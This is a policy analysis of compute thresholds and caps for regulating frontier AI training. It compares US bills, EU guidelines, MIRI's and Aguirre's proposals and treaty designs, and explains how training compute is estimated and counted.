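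The bill would also limit frontier training only loosely, because existing sites could keep running. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site holds some 14,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve weeks. The leading companies already have much larger sites. The moratorium would slow the growth of training runs over several years, but it would not prevent any run that existing sites can handle.

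Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, dismissed the idea as "China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). The bill would partly address his objection by banning exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. That would keep American chips out of Chinese data centres, but China could go on building with its own chips.

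### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue for staying near the light end of the range. They start from a chain of three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each link is imperfect. A few skills get worse with scale before they get better, and how much harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

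Compute can easily be a weak predictor of risk even if each of the three links between them is fairly strong, because the imperfections compound. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and compute affected risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figures.

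Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger light, easily reversed duties, while burdensome or irreversible ones should wait for a more accurate measure. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they would use compute only to select models for scrutiny. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards those models need. Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to trigger closer assessment rather than to decide the remedy. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

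Better measures of danger exist, but unlike compute, they are available too late to serve as a filter. Nobody can count a model's users before its release or test its capabilities before it is at least partly trained.

The paper allows two exceptions. Precautions such as tight security may begin at the compute line if a developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Under European law, for example, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute may also determine the safeguards when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. In general, stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

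Some researchers reject even the filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a field split between those, such as Sara Hooker, who want to avoid compute thresholds because they are poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what the thresholds are for. Their reply is a good defence of a filter, because a later test can correct the filter's mistakes, but not of a cap, which has no later test.

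### Thirty models above the line

Suppose 30 models are above a compute line and three of them are dangerous. A fourth dangerous model is just below the line. Nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous.

| Models | Under a reporting duty | Under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dangerous, above the line | The government hears of them but cannot stop them | Nobody builds them |
| 27 harmless, above the line | Developers file 27 needless reports | The public loses 27 useful models |
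| 1 dangerous, below the line | The government hears nothing | The developer builds it legally |

Whether the line triggers a reporting duty or a cap, nine in ten of the models it catches are harmless, and it misses one dangerous model in four. Under a reporting duty, each false alarm means some paperwork. Under a cap, it means a harmless model doesn't get built, so the cap is worthwhile only if stopping one dangerous model is worth more than having nine harmless ones. Someone who mainly fears better phishing emails will think that a bad trade, but anyone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions of people will readily accept it, and would accept much worse odds too.

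The difference between a reporting duty and a cap grows if the line is lowered to catch the fourth dangerous model. Suppose the lower line covers 60 more models, 59 of them harmless. A reporting duty would then produce 60 more reports, which a competent agency can read, while a cap would block 59 useful models to stop one dangerous one.

Testing can do better than either rule. Suppose officials test all 30 models before release and may refuse any of them. The tests catch two of the three dangerous models and wrongly fail two of the 27 harmless ones. The public gets 25 useful models, and two dangerous ones remain, including the one below the line. This is much better than the cap unless a single dangerous model would be a disaster. But it depends on the tests being that good and on nothing going wrong before the models are tested. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin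 and Barten, 2025) cites a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

A cap also prevents people from gathering the evidence that would support raising it. If nobody trains the 30 models, nobody finds out that 27 of them would have been harmless. A reporting duty produces that evidence, especially if it comes with testing.

### The case for a cap

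Supporters of a cap mostly agree that compute is a poor guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, and fall back on compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They disagree with Heim and Koessler over whether testing a model after training is soon enough. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, which is far more intrusive. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted to steal it (*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*).

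A cap is also easier to check than a judgement about risk, because regulators can count operations without agreeing on what intelligence is or how much danger is acceptable. Aguirre wants crisp definitions for anything that governments prohibit, and would leave grey areas to the institutions that manage permitted systems. A flat limit gives officials no discretion to make exceptions, whereas a permit system lets every developer argue for approval, and a regulator under pressure from an impatient president may give in.

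Scher and colleagues point to arms control, where negotiators have often preferred numerical limits because such limits prevent disputes over wording. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

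The test ban is an imperfect precedent because its limit was hard to verify. Washington and Moscow agreed on the figure but argued for years about whether Soviet explosions had exceeded it, because seismic readings gave only rough estimates. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990. A numerical limit makes the rule clear, but the parties still need a way to detect a breach. They also have to agree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals with an absolute limit on training compute, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

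A cap can, however, make a vague definition enforceable. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence about as loosely as the Sanders and Casar bill does, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it then presumes that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build one, so an inspector would need to prove only that a limit was exceeded. American courts would probably reject that presumption in a criminal trial, where prosecutors have to prove intent. A domestic drafter could get much the same result by making it an offence to knowingly exceed the compute limit.

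### Two lines that rise every day

A scheme posted in 2023 on a discussion site for alignment researchers uses two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, government or international inspectors with no conflict of interest must oversee the training run while it happens. The inspectors get a fixed share of the run's compute to test for dangerous capabilities, and can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions. Above the upper threshold, the scheme forbids the run by default. Developers below the lower threshold can wait until after training to test the model, as long as its outputs do not reach people or vulnerable computer systems before testing.

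A developer can get an exception to the ban only if a supermajority of an expert board finds its safety case convincing and every country in the agreement consents. Both thresholds rise slightly every day, which gradually loosens the ban. This is meant to avoid the sudden leap in capabilities that might follow if a pause ended all at once. If someone discovers a way to train models with less compute, the board can quickly vote to lower the thresholds.

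How much the schedule slows developers depends on the size of the daily step. A rise of 0.1% a day compounds to 44% a year, which would hold growth in training compute far below its historical rate of four- to fivefold a year. At 0.4% a day, the cap would rise more than fourfold a year and hardly slow anyone. The schedule protects developers from a deadlocked board because the cap rises without a vote. But like any fixed date, it doesn't adjust to progress in safety research.

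### Aguirre's cap on training and speed

Aguirre proposes limiting the total compute behind any model's output to 10^27 operations, and the rate at which an AI system runs to 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations per second each would reach that rate. Developers would report their compute once it reached a hundredth of either limit. The speed limit sets his plan apart from current law, because every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training compute rather than inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

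The caps have no listed exemptions, but much AI development would fall below them. The limit on total compute is ten times the American reporting line, which would allow developers about 20 months of growth at the historical rate. Aguirre intends this limit as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he admits that a cap at this level is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For systems below it, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. A developer could escape the strictest liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

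He is much less exact about when the caps should change. Both are "adjustable as appropriate", and he expects that better algorithms may require lower caps or make compute limits irrelevant. He thinks any decision to build more powerful systems should follow deep scientific understanding and a worldwide public discussion. Those are reasonable hopes, but officials could not use them to tell whether it was time to change the caps. His caps are still the easiest to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's rule, because the heaviest consequence applies at the highest number.

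### MIRI's ban at 10^24

MIRI's draft does the reverse and sets a ban very low, at 10^24 operations, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's limit and a hundredth of the American reporting line. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as MIRI's limit. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that rate, a run at MIRI's limit would cost about $700,000, which a small company or a university could afford.

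Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave a margin for error, since nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model and better methods keep reducing the amount. They also want the agreement in place before companies have trained a model whose everyday use governments would need to police.

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. A ban on running these models would be unworkable, because between 50 and 100 had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025 and many have freely downloadable parameters. Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform that many operations. The head of the international body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles,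 medical technology and other work judged safe, even above the banned level, unless the United States or China objected.

Scher and colleagues set demanding conditions for lifting the ban but leave the details open. They suggest an alignment research field with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously. They expect meeting these conditions could take decades. The United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change to the thresholds, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

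Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, and has no government ready to sign it. Whether it is worth these sacrifices depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. They argue that even a 10% chance justifies the plan. For someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000, a ban that reaches university laboratories is very hard to defend, and a stricter version of S. 2938 would make more sense.

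### A treaty that stops only the models that fail

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger oversight rather than an automatic ban. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Public bodies would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the countries in the treaty would have to pause its development.

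The conditional treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models. Every developer above the line faces the same examination and can resume a paused project by satisfying the institutes. The treaty makes no exception for an international research institute, but other proposals do. Tolga Bilge's draft, which Scholefield and colleagues review, reserves training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and bans everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25.

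In the example of the 30 models, this design would let most of the 27 harmless ones go ahead and stop whichever dangerous ones the tests caught. Testing during development could also catch dangerous models before they did damage inside the company. The design keeps most of the advantages of Heim and Koessler's filter and adds the power to stop a run. It looks like the best of the four designs for anyone who believes the tests can be made good enough.

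The proposal is inconsistent, however, about who carries the burden of proof. Under it, the institutes must "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But countries are to pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The difference matters because test results will often be inconclusive. If the developer carries the burden, an inconclusive result stops the run, and the treaty works much like a cap with exceptions. Otherwise, training continues until someone finds proof of danger.

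## Choosing a measure and counting the compute

Applying a threshold of 10^26 operations requires a count of the operations used to train a model. No meter in a data centre shows the total, so the developer has to estimate it from either the model's design or the chips that train it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

An estimate from the design needs two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

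Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, usually short words or pieces of longer ones. The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six.

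Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit of 10^26. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, which increases the compute by 15%. The total rises to about 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the limit.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula uses only the active parameters. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters but used 400 billion for each token, entering the total would make the estimate five times too high.

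The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the developer gets in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, 50,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. They would need about 64 days for the whole run, including reinforcement learning, and would pass 10^26 operations on day 58.

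Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. The same 64 days would yield 9.7 × 10^25 operations at 35% utilisation, which would keep the model under the limit, and 1.24 × 10^26 at 45%. The chip speed used in the calculation also has to match the number format, because a chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas and let the developer choose between them. All operations count equally, whatever their precision. The developer should estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, since it has to reserve the chips by then. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. If it is below the European threshold of 10^25 operations, the developer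 should keep monitoring its compute use in case the total exceeds the threshold.

One example in the guidelines' annex suggests that the two methods can disagree by much more than that. For an unnamed model with a billion parameters, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations from 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at an assumed 50% utilisation. The other method would give the same figure only if the developer had trained the model on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. More likely, the chips ran at well below 50% utilisation or spent some of those hours on other work.

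An error of 30% is tolerable when crossing the threshold triggers a notice. But under a cap of 10^26, a developer that estimated 9.6 × 10^25 in good faith could be using anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, so its run could be legal or illegal. A drafter could apply the cap to the top of the range. A developer that wanted to train close to the limit would then have to measure more carefully.

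### Which operations count

The FRONTIER Act's one-sentence counting rule adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its parameters. Publishing parameters takes no training compute, so the definition does little to clarify which operations count toward the total.

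The Commission begins with a general principle, that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then works through particular cases.

| Use of compute | FRONTIER Act | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | No mention | Counts, unless the data are public |
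| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No mention | Does not count |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | No mention | Does not count |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | No mention | Does not count |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No mention | Does not count |

Synthetic data, which is generated by one model to train another, can determine whether a model exceeds a limit even if the developer uses no reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer in the example used an existing model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of practice problems, then added the best trillion to the training data. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion takes 8 × 10^24 operations. The total is 9.7 × 10^25 if only the trillion tokens that the developer kept count, which is under the American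 threshold, and 1.04 × 10^26 if all 10 trillion count, which is over it. The Commission would count all of them, because the developer had to generate the full set to select the best samples. It exempts publicly available synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

The Commission leaves out failed runs and other experiments whose results the developer discards, as well as research that helps a model only through what the staff learn from it. A developer that counts by hardware has to subtract the hours its chips spent on such work. Leaving it out is sensible if the total is meant to describe one model, because counting this work could give two identical models different totals if one team had made more mistakes. But companies use experiments to find methods that get more out of each operation, so a large part of the compute behind AI progress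 never appears in any model's total.

The exemption for safety tests is easier to defend, since counting them would give developers a reason to test less. The most doubtful exemption is for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. The Commission counts the compute that the larger model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model itself. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a model far above the limit while its own total stays low. Adding the larger model's compute would fix this, but the Commission would then have to decide where to stop, because much of the public internet now contains text from AI models and nearly every new model is trained on some of it.

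A legislature cannot keep such a list current by itself. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and can revise them as techniques change, although they do not bind developers and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold and write criteria for substantial modifications, but it does not expressly let the official set a counting method. A drafter who adds that power should treat it as seriously as the power to change the threshold, because an agency that starts counting the compute used to generate synthetic data tightens the limit even if the figure in the statute stays at 10^26.

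### Building on someone else's model

Companies often take a finished model and train it further. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^22 of its own, which would cost about $7,000 at the rate that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024. The FRONTIER Act includes the original run in the total, so the start-up has arguably trained a model above 10^26 and owes the same basic reports as the company that built the original. The bill's sponsors probably did not intend this, since Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it covers only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The bill would be safer if its text stated that limit.

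European law avoids this result by comparing the new training with the old. A company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For the start-up, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations. Above it, the start-up would have to document only its changes, but it would also take on the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

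The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed number, the same change could fall below the limit for a small model and above it for a large one. But a modifier can apply the fraction only if it knows, or can estimate, how much compute the original took. If it can't, the limit becomes a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. For the start-up, that limit is 12 times stricter. Frontier developers seldom publish their training compute, so a company could face the stricter limit through no fault of its own.

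The Commission may be right to expect a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but much smaller changes can matter too. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning can remove the original developer's safety controls, and nothing suggests that this takes a third of the original compute. The rule also applies to each modification separately, so several companies could together transform a model without any of them becoming responsible for the result. A better rule would keep the one-third test and add a duty for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model above the line, however little compute they use.

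### Objections to compute as a measure

In 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, the AI researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds that people on both sides of the argument still cite. According to *Beyond Training*, she called the thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. She also argued that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training. Two years later, the 10^26 threshold still covers a small group of developers, so it remains usable as a filter, but her second objection has become harder to answer.

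Both the American and European rules count the compute used in training after pre-training, partly because reinforcement learning has grown. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 by pre-training alone. Developers now also use long periods of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of the compute.

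The compute for reinforcement learning is awkward to count from the model's design, because the model generates attempts and is then trained on them. In the running example, the extra 15% would cover about 4.5 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it. A developer that applied the usual formula to the training alone would leave out a quarter of the stage's compute, or more if it discarded many of the attempts. The hardware method avoids this error, provided the developer includes the chips that generate the attempts.

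A model's total compute can also keep rising after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of pre-training through all its developer's updates. A model that begins at 8 × 10^25 operations and gains 5 × 10^24 with each update will pass 10^26 at the fifth. A reporting duty would only require the developer to file a report, but a cap would force it to stop updating the model, even if the next update would have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A drafter could exempt safety training, but the same training stage often teaches both skills and restraint, so someone would have to check what each update was for.

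Equal amounts of compute may produce very different abilities. A developer could use the last 10^25 operations of training on general text or on having the model practise breaking into computer networks, and these choices carry different risks.

Another problem is that existing thresholds don't count the compute used at inference. A developer or user can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem, or use tools and a memory. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even with a tenfold difference, a model well below the threshold could match one above it.

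A total that included inference would mostly measure how popular a model was. The example model needs 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so it would use another 10^26 after writing 125 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, that would take about four months, whatever customers used the model for. Danger depends more on how much compute one user can put behind one task. A thousand copies of the model that each wrote a million tokens may be able to solve a problem that a single copy could not, but they would add only 8 × 10^20 operations to the total, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training run.

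It is therefore better to deal with inference in the tests a model undergoes after crossing a threshold. An evaluator could give the model the time, attempts and tools that a determined attacker could have. Even supporters of thresholds have not worked out how to enforce a rule during inference. According to *Beyond Training*, the most technically detailed proposal for measuring and updating the European threshold covers only training and treats enforcement during inference as an open problem.

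Developers can also reach a given level of ability with less counted compute in several ways, such as reusing parts of older models. Some of these methods are ordinary good engineering, so it is hard to forbid them or to prove that a developer used them to avoid the law. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 operations. American drafters could include a similar power in their laws, so that developers would gain less by staying under the threshold.

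### Measuring something else

Compute is the most common way for laws to define frontier models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other possible measures by when they can be known, how easy they are to measure, and whether an outsider can check them. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report generally advises matching the measure to the purpose of the rule. For example, a test of company size makes sense for a rule meant to protect start-ups, while a test of a particular skill is better for preventing misuse of that skill.

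| Measure | Available before training? | Link to danger | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Loose | Low |
| Cost of training a model | Yes, as an estimate | Loose, and changes with prices | Low, apart from arguments over prices |
| Company revenue | Yes | Very weak | Very low |
| Company spending on AI | Yes | Loose, but includes experiments | Moderate, since firms must separate AI from other costs |
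| Test scores | No, only as a forecast | Closest | High |

Training cost is easy to understand, but it changes with the price of computing. SB 1047 began with a compute threshold alone, and critics complained that it would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper. An amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The 64-day run in the example takes about 77 million chip-hours. The same model, with the same dangers, would escape the bill at $1 an hour, when the run would cost $77 million, but be covered at $2 an hour, when it would cost $154 million.

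Revenue can be read directly from a company's accounts and shows roughly who can afford to comply, so it is reasonable to use it for the heavier duties, as the three state laws do. But it is a very poor measure of danger, because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general tests of company size can miss small developers with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such tests can also catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

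Test scores come closest to measuring what the law is meant to limit. American product law limits the lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure the lead directly. An AI law could set a threshold score on a test of hacking or of help with biological weapons, but people would first have to agree on the test. Letting companies decide whether they are covered is also risky. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that left this decision to companies, many of which then failed to comply.

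*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Unlike a fixed number, this definition needs no revision as the field advances. It would suit an auditor who examines existing systems, but a developer could not use it to decide whether to start a training run, because the developer would have to know in advance how good its own model and its rivals' models would be when the run ended.

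Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use training compute only as a first screen, though they think it may be the most attractive of the cost-based measures. They recommend that legislators make it possible to replace the measure as well as change the numerical limit.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a bigger change, which is to base coverage on the company instead of the model. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on compute or AI research. Dean Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

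They point out that a product may combine several models with other software, and that its abilities increasingly come from that combination and the computing power behind it. Counting one model's training operations misses much of this. Some dangers also come from a developer's conduct rather than from any particular model, such as failing to protect research secrets that would help others build dangerous systems, or failing to notice an employee sabotaging a critical safety system. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as institutions, partly because these companies' products change too fast to write rules for each one.

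This approach handles several of the counting problems well because it covers failed experiments, distillation and systems a company uses only internally. A developer also cannot escape it by dividing its work among several smaller models. It would have covered OpenAI's unreleased system in the July breach, and no one would have needed to establish how that system was trained. Brundage and colleagues similarly think audits should examine a company's security, decisions and internal use of AI along with its models.

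The main weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that it could miss a newcomer. They put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If better methods let a small firm build an equally dangerous model for $20 million, a spending test would miss it for the same reason a compute test would, and a revenue test might miss it too. The proposal also doesn't specify the covered companies' duties, which could range from filing a yearly report to obtaining a licence.

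### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by compute, revenue and spending. A developer enters the lowest tier when it starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and moves up according to its finances over the previous 36 months. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
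|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and safety incidents |
| Large | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The bill counts the finances of a company and its affiliates together, so a developer could not avoid a higher tier by moving work to a subsidiary. Spending counts regardless of how the company records it, and includes training, modification, security and evaluation. It would be better to leave out security and evaluation, since a company near a boundary should not move up a tier because it hired more safety testers. The list does not include running a finished model for customers, so the spending test also largely leaves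 out inference.

The lowest tier had a revenue minimum in an earlier version. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also required a company to have some revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. This excluded companies without revenue, however much they had raised from investors. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised more than $3 billion without earning any revenue. Under the draft, it could have trained a model above 10^26 operations without reporting anything.

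Removing the minimum fixes this, because a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has made a sale. But the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company with no income would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. Reports on new models are due only when the developer makes one available to others, so a company that kept its models to itself would have to report little besides critical safety incidents. The simplest fix would be to drop revenue from the test for the "large" tier. This would add only the very few developers that spend $1 billion on AI in three years while earning less than $50 million.

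Requiring compute in every tier excludes large banks and retailers that train only small models, which answers one objection to judging companies by their size. But a company could also spend $15 billion on AI and have no obligations under the bill if each of its models stayed below 10^26. A drafter who finds Ball and Ramakrishnan persuasive could replace "and" with "or", so that the bill would cover any company that crossed the compute threshold or spent more than a set amount.

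Fewer measures work for a cap, however. A drafter can use revenue and spending to identify the companies that must comply, but not to determine when a training run has to stop. That requires a limit on the number of operations and a counting method that engineers can apply during the run.

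## Setting the number and revising it

No experiment has found the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, so lawmakers have set thresholds by looking at existing models and deciding how many to cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives figures for publicly known models that illustrate this choice at the end of 2023, when the American and European thresholds were new.

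| Line | Known models above it at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 19 |
| 10^23 | 54 |

Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, above every existing model. A threshold that high burdens no one at first and gives the government time to hire people who can understand the reports. But it exempts every model already in use, and it may be a long time before any model crosses it. The first known model to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Trump revoked the order before Grok-3 came out, though while it was in force companies also had to report training runs that were planned or under way.

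European negotiators set their threshold at 10^25, just below the training compute of the strongest models of the day. That covered GPT-4 and a few others from the start, and left out developers that were a year or so behind. A threshold well below the frontier, such as the 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty, leaves a margin for error but also covers many harmless models and some developers that cannot afford a compliance department.

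A cap just above the compute used to train the largest existing model stops the next generation without taking anything away from anyone. If the cap is at or below that level, it forbids companies to repeat training runs they have already completed, so the drafter also has to say what happens to the models they have already built.

The two thresholds were a factor of ten apart, so they would cover different kinds of company. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 35 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. He added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, for a total of $104 million. A run of 10^25 came to about $10 million.

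Clark wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French start-up Mistral was one of these. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He seems to have been right. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 puts Mistral's largest model of early 2024 at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, barely over the EU's threshold and next to a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

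### Why a fixed number goes wrong

The growth in training compute is an argument for raising the limit over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. At that pace, a limit set at the frontier would be about a tenth of the frontier 17 months later, and companies would cross it with models that were no longer remarkable.

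Better methods and data also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is an argument for lowering the cap. Suppose the ability to help someone make a biological weapon first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for it falls threefold a year. After one year it takes 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and after two years 1.1 × 10^25. A cap of 10^26 that just prevented the dangerous model when it became law would, two years later, let a company build an equally capable one with a ninth of the permitted compute.

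Threefold is near the low end of the published estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives it from the falling price of running models that reach a given benchmark score. It uses only open models, to exclude the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The result measures how cheaply models run, so it is only indirect evidence about training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the estimates for training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate.

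| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What takes 10^26 today takes, in two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

In the first row of the table, a legislature that reviews the limit every few years can more or less keep up. In the last row, sixteen H100 chips could do the training in about a month.

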